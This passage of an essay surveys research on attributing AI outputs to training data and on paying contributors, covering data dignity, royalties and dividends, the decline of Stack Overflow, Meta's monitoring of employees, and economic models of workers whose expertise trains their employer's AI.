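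Different methods also give different answers. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Methods that used different kinds of information (gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words) mostly disagreed about the overall ranking of the training documents. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supported their claim. According to the literature review in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), influence estimates for large language models can also correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data.

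The most direct evidence on payment comes from music. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) further trained a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time. This gave them the true effect of leaving out each artist, which they compared with the estimates. Two methods were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand, which would have produced very different royalties. For six artists under one method and three under the other, the scores tended to move in the opposite direction to the true effect.

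Zhang and colleagues asked when a royalty based on the scores would serve artists and the platform better than a fixed fee. The royalty was better for at most one of the 22 artists. In a second experiment, with a hundred artists and a model that writes melodies and harmonies, it was better for none. Achieving half the benefit of perfect attribution would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher. Even this comparison favors royalties, because it counts matching pay to contribution as a benefit in itself. Without that assumption, the fixed fee is always better in their analysis, since artists dislike unpredictable income and the platform has to compensate them for it.

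### How a developer can lower the scores

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to change the result. In *FU-AUTHOR*, a November 2026 workshop paper, Keating, Torp and colleagues examined a developer that wants to pay less but obeys the rules. They trained a small language model from scratch on 20 popular out-of-copyright books. In each of five versions of the experiment, they treated 15 of the books as belonging to authors owed payment and the other five as free for the developer to use.

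The model continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, an independent auditor ranked all the training examples by their influence on the next character, and the payment was split equally among the top 1,000. The auditor used either TRAK or LoGra, a version of influence functions designed for large language models. The developer could not see the scores, choose the method or alter the books.

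It could, however, keep training its model. In the mildest version, it only trained the model further on the authors' 15 books. In the others, it also trained the model to forget the five free books, either gently or strongly.

| Model | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Next characters predicted correctly | Continuations matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
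| Further training only | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| With gentle forgetting | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| With strong forgetting | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

In the strongest version, the authors' share fell by 62.5 per cent under TRAK and 16.7 per cent under LoGra. The largest drop for any one author under TRAK was 88.6 per cent. Yet the output sounded more like the authors' books than before. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge, picked the book the excerpt came from.

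This happens because once a model has learned a passage well, small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss on that passage, so the gradient is small and the score is low. TRAK's Q also lowers the scores of well-learned passages. When the model forgets the free books, their gradients grow and their scores rise. A developer that gets more out of an author's book can therefore end up paying her less for it. Keating and colleagues also cite earlier work in which contributors exploited the same weakness, raising their scores by making their data harder to learn.

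The fourth column of the table is evidence against the claim that the developer keeps the full value of the books. In the strongest version, the model's accuracy at predicting the next character in unseen passages from the authors' books fell from 68.1 to 48.4 per cent. Few companies would damage a product that much to save on royalties. Further training alone reduced accuracy less, but it cut the authors' share by only 9.1 per cent under TRAK and 6.9 per cent under LoGra. Gentle forgetting is perhaps more worrying, since it cut the authors' share under TRAK by 35.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by ten points.

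The model was also tiny, with about 11 million parameters, and the experiments covered only two attribution methods and English-language books and scripts. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They have shown that a developer can lower the scores without breaking any rule, but they do not claim that every payment rule based on attribution has this flaw. Anyone designing such a scheme for large models would need to test for it first.

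### Individual shares or group shares

One response is that an approximate share is better than none. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this view in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, though they do not defend an approximate share for every contributor. They call attribution for language models "largely unsolved" and say causal methods require too much computation at full scale. But they think people can start without a perfect method. In their view, creators, users, publishers and AI companies should negotiate what attribution is for in each kind of use, what to trace and how to trace it, then check the results and renegotiate if necessary.

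The parties could agree to trace resemblance, causal influence, or just whether a developer used someone's work. In one imagined arrangement, a writing assistant's developer pays a licence fee for all its training data, plus a tiny amount to an author whenever the assistant suggests something very similar to a rare element of her work. Wührl and colleagues see an early example of such bargaining in a deal between Danish news publishers and the company ProRata, whose system traces answers to articles it looks up. This avoids the hardest problem, because the retrieved articles are already known.

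Refusing to measure individual contributions also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform terms are worst for creators with distinctive styles, who have the best alternatives and are the hardest to replace if they leave. Programmers like Tim Davis, whose code Copilot reproduced in large chunks, could reasonably object to an equal split with people whose code made no difference.

The opposing view is that when many contributions are interchangeable, no fact determines each person's exact share. The facts about the nurses are that any 60 of them were enough and any 59 were not. Leave-one-out gives each nurse a share of zero and the Shapley value gives each 1/100, and neither is a mistake. The 1/100 comes from a decision to treat equal contributors equally and make the shares add up, not from anything in a nurse's notes.

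Random variation in training strengthens this argument. Training the same model twice on the same data, with the examples in a different order, gives slightly different results. Sindlinger and colleagues note that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to this variation. If one nurse's effect is smaller than the difference between two runs, two honest auditors could disagree about whether her notes helped.

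Her average effect over many runs still seems to be a fact, so the claim that there is no fact at all is too strong for real models. But finding that average could take thousands of training runs, which would cost far more than any payment it could justify. If the estimate is mostly noise, paying by it would move money from some nurses to others at random, which an equal split would avoid at no cost.

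The two sides are therefore right about different contributors. The Shapley value gives the interchangeable nurses equal shares, which only requires counting them. Only one nurse recorded the transfers to intensive care, and retraining the model once without her notes would make the sign disappear, which any auditor would notice. Measuring one person's contribution is worth attempting when leaving her out visibly changes the output, or when the output closely resembles something distinctive that she wrote. For everyone else, setting a share for the group makes more sense.

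Zahn and colleagues found some support for measuring at a coarser level. In their experiments on small data sets, when errors in single examples were hard to detect, judging whole contributors improved the results 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as judging examples one by one. But the 22 music catalogues were already large groups of songs, and the scores for nearly all were still too noisy for royalties. A developer can also manipulate grouped scores, unlike a fee agreed before training. Manipulation cut the combined share of 15 authors by 62.5 per cent.

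Group shares also depend on how people draw the groups. Suppose that 60 of the hundred nurses work on one large ward and the rest on four wards of ten. If each nurse counts separately, the large ward's nurses together get 60 per cent. If each ward counts as one contributor, the Shapley value gives the large ward everything, because it can produce the warning sign by itself and the other four together cannot. The nurses would have to agree on the groups before calculating shares, and those on the small wards would have good reason to insist on counting individuals.

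## The data dignity proposal to pay contributors

Even a perfect measurement of each nurse's influence would not show that anyone owed her money. The best-known argument that companies should pay contributors comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who works at Microsoft. Under his proposal, which he calls data dignity, people would get recognition and payment for the data that digital systems rely on, as they do for other work, so the idea is also called data as labour.

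### From free services to chatbots

Lanier made the case in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). He objected to companies providing free online services in exchange for people's data. In a conversation on the website Edge, he gave the example of translators, whose work goes into the text collections that digital services depend on, while the money goes to whoever runs the computers. He compared telling translators that they are helping the AI to telling pyramid builders that they were serving a deity when they were serving an elite.

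Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) turned the complaint into an economic proposal in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They argue that data, which companies usually treat as capital they created by observing people, is at least partly the users' labour. Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, two of the paper's five authors, wrote a commentary on it with the same title for the Brookings Institution. They think the word "labour" matters because people respect labour and because workers produce better goods when they have an incentive to. They explain that users go unpaid because a few large companies buy most of the data, and such buyers, called monopsonists, profit by paying little and buying less. Their remedies include more competition, a minimum data wage, and data labour unions that could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data.

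In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, also from 2018, Lanier and Weyl proposed "mediators of individual data", bodies that would negotiate payment for their members. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, written as if from the future, describes similar bodies called data coalitions. Members control a coalition by voting, directly or through delegates, and can switch to another.

Lanier applied the idea to chatbots in *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay in The New Yorker. *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), UCTV's summary of his talk about the essay, says he sees a large model as a collaboration among the people who provided its data, not as a participant. In another essay, USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he writes that a model "simply finds hidden correspondences in what people did". That description fits the nurses'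 warning sign well, although the pattern was far from simple to find.

### From an output back to a contributor

Lanier's plan relies on what he calls a provenance calculation, which would estimate how much particular inputs influenced an output. Combined with the mediating bodies, it would work roughly like this:

1. A user pays for an output, or the company earns advertising money from it.
2. The provenance calculation identifies the contributions that influenced the output most.
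3. The company pays part of the revenue to the bodies that represent those contributors.
4. Each body divides the money among its members under rules they have agreed on.

One of Lanier's examples is a watercolour of a cat parachuting while playing a mandolin. The calculation might trace the style to a few watercolourists, whose mediator would collect a fraction of a cent for each of them. It would be less able to trace the warning sign to particular nurses, because no nurse's notes stand out. The nurses' mediator would therefore receive one sum for all hundred and probably split it equally.

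A simpler version already exists. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes how the picture agency Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and shares revenue with the people who made the pictures. The developers pay for the collection, so nobody has to trace a particular output to its sources.

The argument for paying contributors has four premises:

1. What a model produces depends on people's contributions.
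2. A company that profits from people's contributions owes them payment.
3. Someone can work out who should get how much.
4. Payment keeps people contributing, and without it the supply of new knowledge will shrink.

Someone who doesn't think contributors are owed a debt could still support paying them so that they keep sharing knowledge, as a town might pay for a lighthouse.

### One more person's data is worth almost nothing

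A model trained on a million people's writing would be practically the same without any one of them. If a price reflects what one more contribution adds, the right price for each person's writing is close to zero, and it seems odd to say that the model depends on any single contributor.

But the model does depend on the million together, and the price is low partly because of how they sell. Suppose the warning sign is worth $60,000 to the developer, which needs any 60 of the hundred sets of notes. If the nurses sell separately, 40 of them will sell nothing, so each has a reason to sell first and for less, and the price falls towards whatever it costs a nurse to hand over her notes. RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes data coalitions, calls this a race to the bottom. If one body sells for all hundred, the developer can't get the sign without it, and the two sides can bargain over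 the full $60,000, or $600 a nurse.

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of one AI company buying from many creators. Even when every creator has firm property rights and negotiating costs nothing, the company's market power keeps prices so low that creators put in less effort than would be best for society. The shortfall is worst for the most original creators, because the company prefers representative data that follows common trends. Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty.

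In their model, both problems disappear if an intermediary bargains for everyone and pays each creator according to what her work adds to the total benefit. They present this as a benchmark, not a finished policy, because it assumes that the intermediary knows everything relevant and always acts for its members. Current attribution methods can't reliably measure what each person's work adds. An intermediary that bargained for everyone could also demand too much or refuse to sell at all. Collective bargaining is still a good answer to the objection about marginal value, but it only supports a claim for the group and leaves open what each member should get.

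### Whether learning from people creates a debt

People profit from one another's writing all the time without owing anything. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) supports paying contributors but gives a good example for the other side. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her company's products much faster, and gets a promotion and a raise. She would not have got them without the post, but it would be unreasonable to say she owes the blogger money. If a model also learns from its training data and produces something new, perhaps its developer owes nothing either.

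Unlike the engineer, a model can take the blogger's readers by answering everyone who would otherwise have visited the blog. Kandpal and Raffel cite the concern that models can outcompete the people whose work they learned from. This is a reasonable ground for payment, but it means the debt comes from displacing someone, and learning from her is not enough to create it. Translators can make that complaint, but the nurses can't, because a warning sign does not replace their notes and the hospital has already paid them for writing those.

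Lanier and Weyl's second answer is that users never had a way to negotiate over payment, so their acceptance of free services does not show that the exchange was fair. This criticism seems right, and it supports giving contributors some bargaining power. But it does not establish what fair bargaining would have produced, which for some contributors might have been only a free service.

### How much money there would be

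The payments may be too small to matter. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the discussion site Reddit earned $36 million from licensing its data in one quarter, against $549 million from advertising. At that rate, licensing would bring in $144 million a year. If 100 million people have posted on Reddit (a round number chosen for the example) and the company kept none of the licensing money, an equal split would give each of them $1.44 a year. If half of the money went to the million most active, that half would give them $72 each.

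A supporter can reply that $144 million is the price in a market where the writers have no say. Kandpal and Raffel instead estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that writers produce 30 words a minute, with practically no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, about a fifth of a cent per word, a 2,000-word blog post costs $4, a novel $150, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560. The encyclopedia's fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing.

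At this rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. Kandpal and Raffel applied the rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the cost of each model's training text with the cost of training it, including hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. The text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model. It would have cost 300 times as much for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was cheap to train. They also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train such models. It was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them, including three for which it was more than their entire revenue.

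These figures measure how much work went into the text, not what it is worth to a developer or what anyone owes for it. Most of the writers wrote for other reasons, and a developer that had to commission every word would buy far fewer. The total is enormous only because so many people wrote, and the method would not make individuals rich. Someone who has posted a hundred answers of 200 words each would get a single payment of about $43.

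Kandpal and Raffel conclude that paying in advance would leave only the wealthiest companies able to train the largest models. They suggest looking into royalties, a percentage of whatever the model earns, which would spread the cost over time and let contributors gain if the model did well. They also point out that any payment would be hard to deliver, because most web pages carry no machine-readable record of their author, and a company that had a name still wouldn't know where to send the money. So for much of the older web, no one could assign shares to people even if they could calculate them. A mediating body could pool small sums and spend them on something its members use, but it would still have to know who its members were.

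Payment by contribution also favours people who already have a lot on record. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, about 95 per cent of the people who posted in the year before ChatGPT posted fewer than ten times (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*). Only 2.2 per cent were regular contributors who mainly wrote answers. The gap between languages is probably wider. Speakers of languages with little text online already get worse models, and they would get smaller payments too. In principle their text should be worth more because it is scarce. The originality penalty suggests that companies would not offer a premium for it unprompted, but a mediating body could insist on one.

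### Whether people stop contributing

There is good evidence that people post less in public once models can answer their questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to the other sites. It fell among beginners and experts alike, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the lost posts were not just poor or basic ones.

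The number of new questions has kept falling, almost to zero. PPC Land reports 1.3 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 there were 1,442, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. Not all of this is due to AI, since weekly posts had already dropped from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and users had long complained of hostile moderation.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from a third before ChatGPT's release to 6.7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in topics on which the site already had plenty of material. In an earlier study reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Sharma and Li found a similar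 shift towards new questions, which made up 40.9 per cent of posts after seven months.

Han and colleagues' percentages are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of hard questions may have fallen too. If the percentages held for the whole site, people asked about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

Kim and colleagues studied who posted in the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers, though askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mainly asked questions began to write more answers. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them than before.

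All this supports the claim that the public supply shrinks, but it gives little reason to think payment would restore it. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot in seconds has no need to post the question, and the experts have fewer questions to answer. Paying her to post it anyway would usually waste money. Payment makes more sense for the hard questions that models still get wrong, because an expert's answer is valuable and the expert may have stopped looking at the site. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also note that much of the exchange now takes place in private chats, whose contents belong to the AI company. The company may therefore have plenty of new material while its competitors and the public go without, and so have less reason to pay for public writing.

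A study of photographers comes closer to testing whether people contribute less because of how others use their work. In 2020 Unsplash, a site where photographers give their pictures away, released data on 25,000 nature photographs for uses that included training commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares the photographers in that release with others on the site. Those in the release were more likely to leave, and those who stayed uploaded about 40 per cent less per month. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the release cut back almost twice as much as those with one. Their activity on Instagram did not change, so they had not given up photography. Peukert and colleagues roughly estimate that releasing the site's whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the flow of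 new pictures. Nobody offered these photographers money, so the study can't show whether payment would have kept them contributing.

Payment might even have driven some contributors away. People answer strangers' questions out of generosity, to practise a skill or to build a reputation, and a few cents could make a gift feel like badly paid piecework. Payment would also reward whatever the provenance calculation counts, so some people would flood the site with posts written to score well. Lanier and Weyl instead expect payment to bring respect and better work. Neither side has tested this on contributors to AI models. But Reddit already sells its users' posts, so it is too late to keep the market out of sharing. The remaining choice is whether the writers get any of the money, and a mediating body could let members who dislike being paid give their share away.

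### Paying everyone the same

An alternative to paying contributors is a dividend, paid from AI companies' income to everyone equally, whether or not they contributed anything. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for a "data dividend" for the state's citizens in February 2019, and Noema's *Data As Labor* reported that a legislative task force was working out what that might mean. A public fund could also collect the money and pay it out each year.

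A dividend can be paid without tracing who wrote what, so its supporters do not have to assume that anyone can work out individual shares. They also do not have to show that profiting from a person's writing creates a debt to that person, only that the public as a whole supplied the data. They could even base their argument only on the jobs that AI may replace, a worry that Lanier and Weyl share, and then they would not need the premise that models depend on contributions. The objection about people who are already well recorded no longer applies either, since a farmer who has never posted anything gets as much as a prolific blogger.

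A dividend gives people no new reason to share knowledge, because they get the same amount whether they answer questions or not. It also gives no recognition to people who made a distinctive contribution, such as the programmer Tim Davis, whose code Copilot reproduced. And it would probably be limited to one state or country. A dividend for Californians, for example, would leave out a programmer in Lagos whose answers the same model learned from.

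A dividend doesn't make the sums larger either. Reddit's $144 million, divided among roughly 340 million Americans, is 42 cents each. A dividend worth having would need to draw on AI companies' profits in general, and the argument for that is closer to the one for an ordinary tax. For people whose contributions are interchangeable, a dividend still seems the better choice, because it gets them about as much as individual royalties would and costs far less to run. Payment by contribution is easier to defend for people whose work is distinctive, or whose answers models still need.

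### People who never put their knowledge into words

Lanier's phrase "what people did" and the definition of data labour that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports are both broad enough to cover unarticulated knowledge. That definition, "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation", includes clicks and browsing. A person can do data labour in this sense without stating anything or knowing that she has done it, so the nurses qualify.

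The payment scheme serves the nurses less well than the definition does. A provenance calculation that identifies the most influential inputs suits the watercolourist with a recognisable style. When a pattern is spread over a hundred people's notes, no one's contribution may be influential enough to earn a payment. An older nurse who had been acting on the warning sign without knowing it would get no more than her colleagues, because the calculation doesn't distinguish a note that reflects years of practice from an irrelevant one. The nurses would be paid only if they made a claim as a group, and they would first have to learn that their notes had produced something valuable.

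A definition this broad also covers the patients, who left their lunches and asked the time. Their behaviour is on record, just as the nurses' observations are. If recorded behaviour counts as a contribution, a mediating body for the warning sign would have to represent the patients too. As more kinds of data count, more people would have to be paid, and data dignity would become more like a dividend paid to everyone.

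Even so, data dignity and a dividend would pay some people very differently. Suppose one of the nurses is unusually good at calming frightened patients through how she sits with them and when she speaks, but afterwards writes only "settled" in the notes. A model can learn almost nothing of her skill from that. Data dignity would pay her for the one word, while a dividend would pay her the same as everybody else.

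## Workers whose expertise trains their employer's AI

A model would learn far more from a recording of the nurse calming her patient than from the word "settled" in her notes. Many employers now have such recordings. Customer-support agents are the clearest example, because they work by typing into a chat window and the company keeps the transcript.

### What a support tool passed on

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 support agents at a large software company and its subcontractors. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave them a chat assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. It ran on an early GPT model from OpenAI, so the size of its effect is a poor guide to current tools, and how it helped is more informative.

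Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. With the assistant, an agent with two months' experience did as well as an unassisted agent with more than six months' experience. The researchers think the model learned from transcripts what good agents do differently, including things those agents could not have written down, and that the assistant made this knowledge available to the other agents.

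Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most direct evidence is the wording of the chats. Once low-skilled agents had the assistant, they began to write more like high-skilled ones. Agents also kept some of their gains when the assistant was down, and those who had followed its suggestions closely kept more. They seem to have learned from the suggestions and not just pasted them, although agents who follow advice closely may simply be quick learners. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems about right.

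The agents whose habits spread gained little from it, and the quality of their chats may have fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employers generally don't pay top workers for what they add to the training data, though without those contributions AI systems may be worse at learning to handle new problems. They leave open what the pay should be.

These agents have a better claim to credit than most of the hundred nurses, because good agents already know how to handle an angry customer and do it every day. They are also easier to identify. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports that AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its top performers, and that transcripts may carry a label showing that a recognised top performer wrote them. A company that can label top performers' chats for training can also pay them a bonus, without tracing any particular reply to one agent.

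Employers want more of this material because general-purpose models often lack it. The columnist Sarah O'Connor gives an example in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026). The investment firm Bridgewater tested whether versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT could pick out news that mattered to its investment decisions. The models were right only about half the time, and better prompts did not help, because an expert can put into a prompt only what she can say. Bridgewater then used its experts and data to fine-tune a smaller model, which was right about 85 per cent of the time.

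O'Connor compares this with what Frederick Winslow Taylor did in the early twentieth century. Taylor, an engineer, sent managers with stopwatches into American factories to record what the workers knew. She thinks this method won't work now, because training an AI system well requires the employees' consent and active help. Meta, which owns Facebook, tried something closer to Taylor's method.

### Keystrokes at Meta

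In April 2026 Meta installed software on employees' computers that recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens. It said that models meant to do everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them" (Toohey 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta said it used the data only to train these models. The economists Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, report that many employees nevertheless believed they were training their replacements. Meta was cutting about 10 per cent of its workforce at the time. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the programme or make it optional.

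In early June Meta began letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. On 22 June Meta paused the whole programme because it had let the entire company see sensitive data, as Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

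So the petition probably led to the half-hour pauses, and the leak to the other changes. The pauses were a weak form of consent, because an employee who never wanted Meta to record her would have had to press pause all day or ask for an exemption from an employer that had just been laying people off.

Most American workers have less choice than that. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 per cent of US firms said they collected data on their workers through monitoring tools. Of those firms, 90 per cent said workers could not opt out.

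### What people do when they find out

Workers who can't opt out of being recorded can still limit what there is to record. Cullen and colleagues, economists at Harvard and MIT, tested whether workers would do this. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 employed Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and showed each of them one of two short animations. Both explained that AI can help with customer chats, file expense reports and make slides. One also explained that companies can train such systems on records of employees doing those tasks.

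The researchers then asked people how willing they were to share what they knew with their employers by giving a recorded demonstration, writing detailed documentation, accepting more monitoring, or handing over work-related messages and chatbot prompts from personal accounts. People who had learned about the training scored 35 per cent higher on an index of unwillingness. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

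Saying in a survey that you would refuse your boss has no consequences, so the researchers also offered people a real choice about taking surveys, a job everyone in the sample did. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a March 2026 version of the study in which 971 participants could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation about training, 41 per cent refused, against 25 per cent of the others. This is better evidence because refusing meant giving up money. The choice still differs from one about a career's worth of expertise, where people have more to protect but a manager may notice if they refuse.

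Workers have plenty of knowledge to withhold, and withholding it is easy. In the 2025 version, more than 80 per cent of participants said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employers had not written down. Gans and Landry report that 91 per cent of workers in the 2026 version named at least one way to limit what their employers record, most often talking off the record and writing less detailed documents.

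Cullen and colleagues also asked people who had seen the explanation what they wanted the law to do. Most supported a ban on training AI with monitoring data, and most supported letting workers sell their data as a group. The most popular option, supported by 70 per cent, was giving each worker the right to sell her own data. The researchers then built a mathematical model in which that right can leave every worker worse off.

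### Selling separately and selling together

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period the firm and the workers bargain over pay, and each worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it. The firm can't see what she knows, so it can't tie her pay to how much she reveals. The firm and the workers also can't fix the second period's pay in advance. What the workers reveal in the first period trains an AI system. In the second period the firm can use that system to fill a job if it fails to agree with a worker, which strengthens its bargaining position.

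Workers who don't realise that their work trains their employer's AI reveal everything, and their pay falls later. Those who do realise it hold back, which immediately reduces output and makes the AI worse. They can earn less both now, because they produce less, and later, because even a mediocre AI weakens their position. The firm sometimes loses too, and would do better to promise never to train on its workers' data.

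To see what ownership changes, suppose that two support agents, Dana and Eli, each do work worth $40 an hour to their firm. The firm splits the gain from any deal equally with the other party, so without AI each agent earns $20 an hour. In the second period, an AI trained on one agent's chats could do either job and produce $48 an hour, or $56 if it were trained on both agents' chats. An agent who makes no deal gets nothing. The numbers are invented, but they follow the logic of the model.

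| Arrangement in the second period | Total output an hour | Each agent gets | The firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $80 | $20 | $40 |
| The firm owns the chats, and the agents had not realised what they were for | $112 | $0 | $112 |
| Dana and Eli each own their chats | $112 | $8 | $96 |
| Dana and Eli own the chats together | $112 | $28 | $56 |

Individual ownership does end the withholding. Dana can refuse to let the firm train on her chats, so doing her best work in them no longer gives anything away, and better chats give her more to sell. The trouble starts when she sells them:

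1. The firm expects to make a deal with Eli. If Dana refuses, it can train the AI on his chats alone and have it do both jobs for $48 each, or $96 in all.
2. If she agrees, the AI does both jobs for $56 each, or $112.
3. Her agreement therefore adds only $16, and her half of that is $8.
4. Eli is in the same position, so he gets $8 as well.

Dana would rather have her old $20, but refusing to sell her chats would not bring it back, because an AI trained on Eli's chats does her job better than she does. If Eli refused instead, the firm would pay Dana well because hers would be the only chats for sale. So each has a reason to sell whether or not the other does. If their chats taught the AI exactly the same things, neither would get anything.

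The nurses had a similar problem when they sold their notes separately, but they risked only a low price. Dana's sale also costs Eli his wage. That loss is a data externality, an effect of one person's data on someone else.

If Dana and Eli jointly own the chats and bargain together over wages, a failed negotiation leaves the firm with neither agents nor AI. The whole $112 then depends on reaching a deal, and the agents get half of it, $28 each. The firm gets the other $56, which is more than the $40 it got without AI. A ban on recording would only return everyone to the top row, where there is $32 less to share.

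Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out disagreements within a union. If Dana's chats taught the AI most of what it knows, she might not accept an equal split. Joint ownership also does little for the two of them if the firm can buy equally good chats from a contractor. Still, unions have won terms of this kind. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild secured a contract that barred studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

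### A trainer who comes out ahead

Gans and Landry reach almost the opposite result. In their model, a worker employed to train the AI that will replace her is better off than if the AI did not exist. They start from a standard theory that firms pay more than they have to because workers with nothing to lose by being fired have no reason to make an effort.

Suppose slacking saves a worker effort she values at $1,000 a month, and the firm has a 10 per cent chance each month of catching and firing her if she slacks. To keep her working, the job must be worth at least $10,000 more to her than unemployment, because a 10 per cent chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $1,000.

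Now the firm adds an AI system that learns from her work. Each month she works properly, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will finish learning, which ends her job. If she slacks, it learns nothing, but she has a 10 per cent chance of losing the job that month. Slacking therefore adds only five percentage points to her monthly risk, so the job must be worth $20,000 to her before that extra risk costs her $1,000. The firm has to pay her enough to make the job worth that much.

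She can also do the job well but obstruct the training, for example by dealing with customers on channels the firm doesn't record. She will do this if the AI learns faster than the firm can catch people obstructing it. Faster training also requires higher pay, so a firm that pays only wages may train its AI more slowly than it could. If the AI would learn very quickly, the necessary wage may be so high that the firm hires nobody, and the job disappears even though no AI ever learns to do it.

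A bonus on completion solves both problems for the firm. If it promises her $10,000 when the AI finishes learning, the bonus replaces what the job was worth to her, so she loses nothing when the job ends. The firm can go back to the ordinary wage and train at full speed, and she no longer gains from the AI. But this works only if she believes the promise. Gans and Landry point out that the firm saves money by denying that her cooperation completed the training, and she would struggle to prove otherwise because attribution methods are so unreliable.

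The two models differ mainly in when the firm sets the pay. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the firm and the worker bargain again after the AI has learned, so the firm can use the AI as a threat. In Gans and Landry's model, the firm sets the pay when it hires the worker, before the AI knows anything, and needs her help to train it. Their model also has only one worker at a time, so no colleague's recordings can undercut hers. She can obstruct the training without producing less, whereas withholding in Cullen and colleagues' model always lowers output.

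Gans and Landry think both effects could occur in one company, with pay rising while a system learns and then falling for the workers who remain. O'Connor reports that Ford rehired veteran engineers to improve its automated quality systems. Gans and Landry's model seems to fit people like these engineers, who can ask for good terms before they teach anything. Meta's employees already had jobs when the recording began, so their position was closer to Dana and Eli's.

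### Sharing with colleagues and sharing with AI

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguished objections to AI in particular from a general dislike of giving expertise away. Their experiment involved 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each worked through a realistic problem from their own field. The human resources problem was an employee's private complaint about a manager, which the employee did not want filed. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned their responses into a list of reusable points, which they could correct.

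They then decided whether to put the material in a company repository. Song and colleagues told half of them, chosen at random, that other professionals would use it, and the other half that AI systems would. Of the 31 people told that professionals would use it, 30 agreed to share, compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI would.

That is a difference of seven refusals against one, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. The participants were also paid to take part and were free to refuse, while employees often can't refuse at work. The researchers also didn't specify what the AI would do with the material, so some participants may have been refusing to train a model and others refusing to let one act on their advice.

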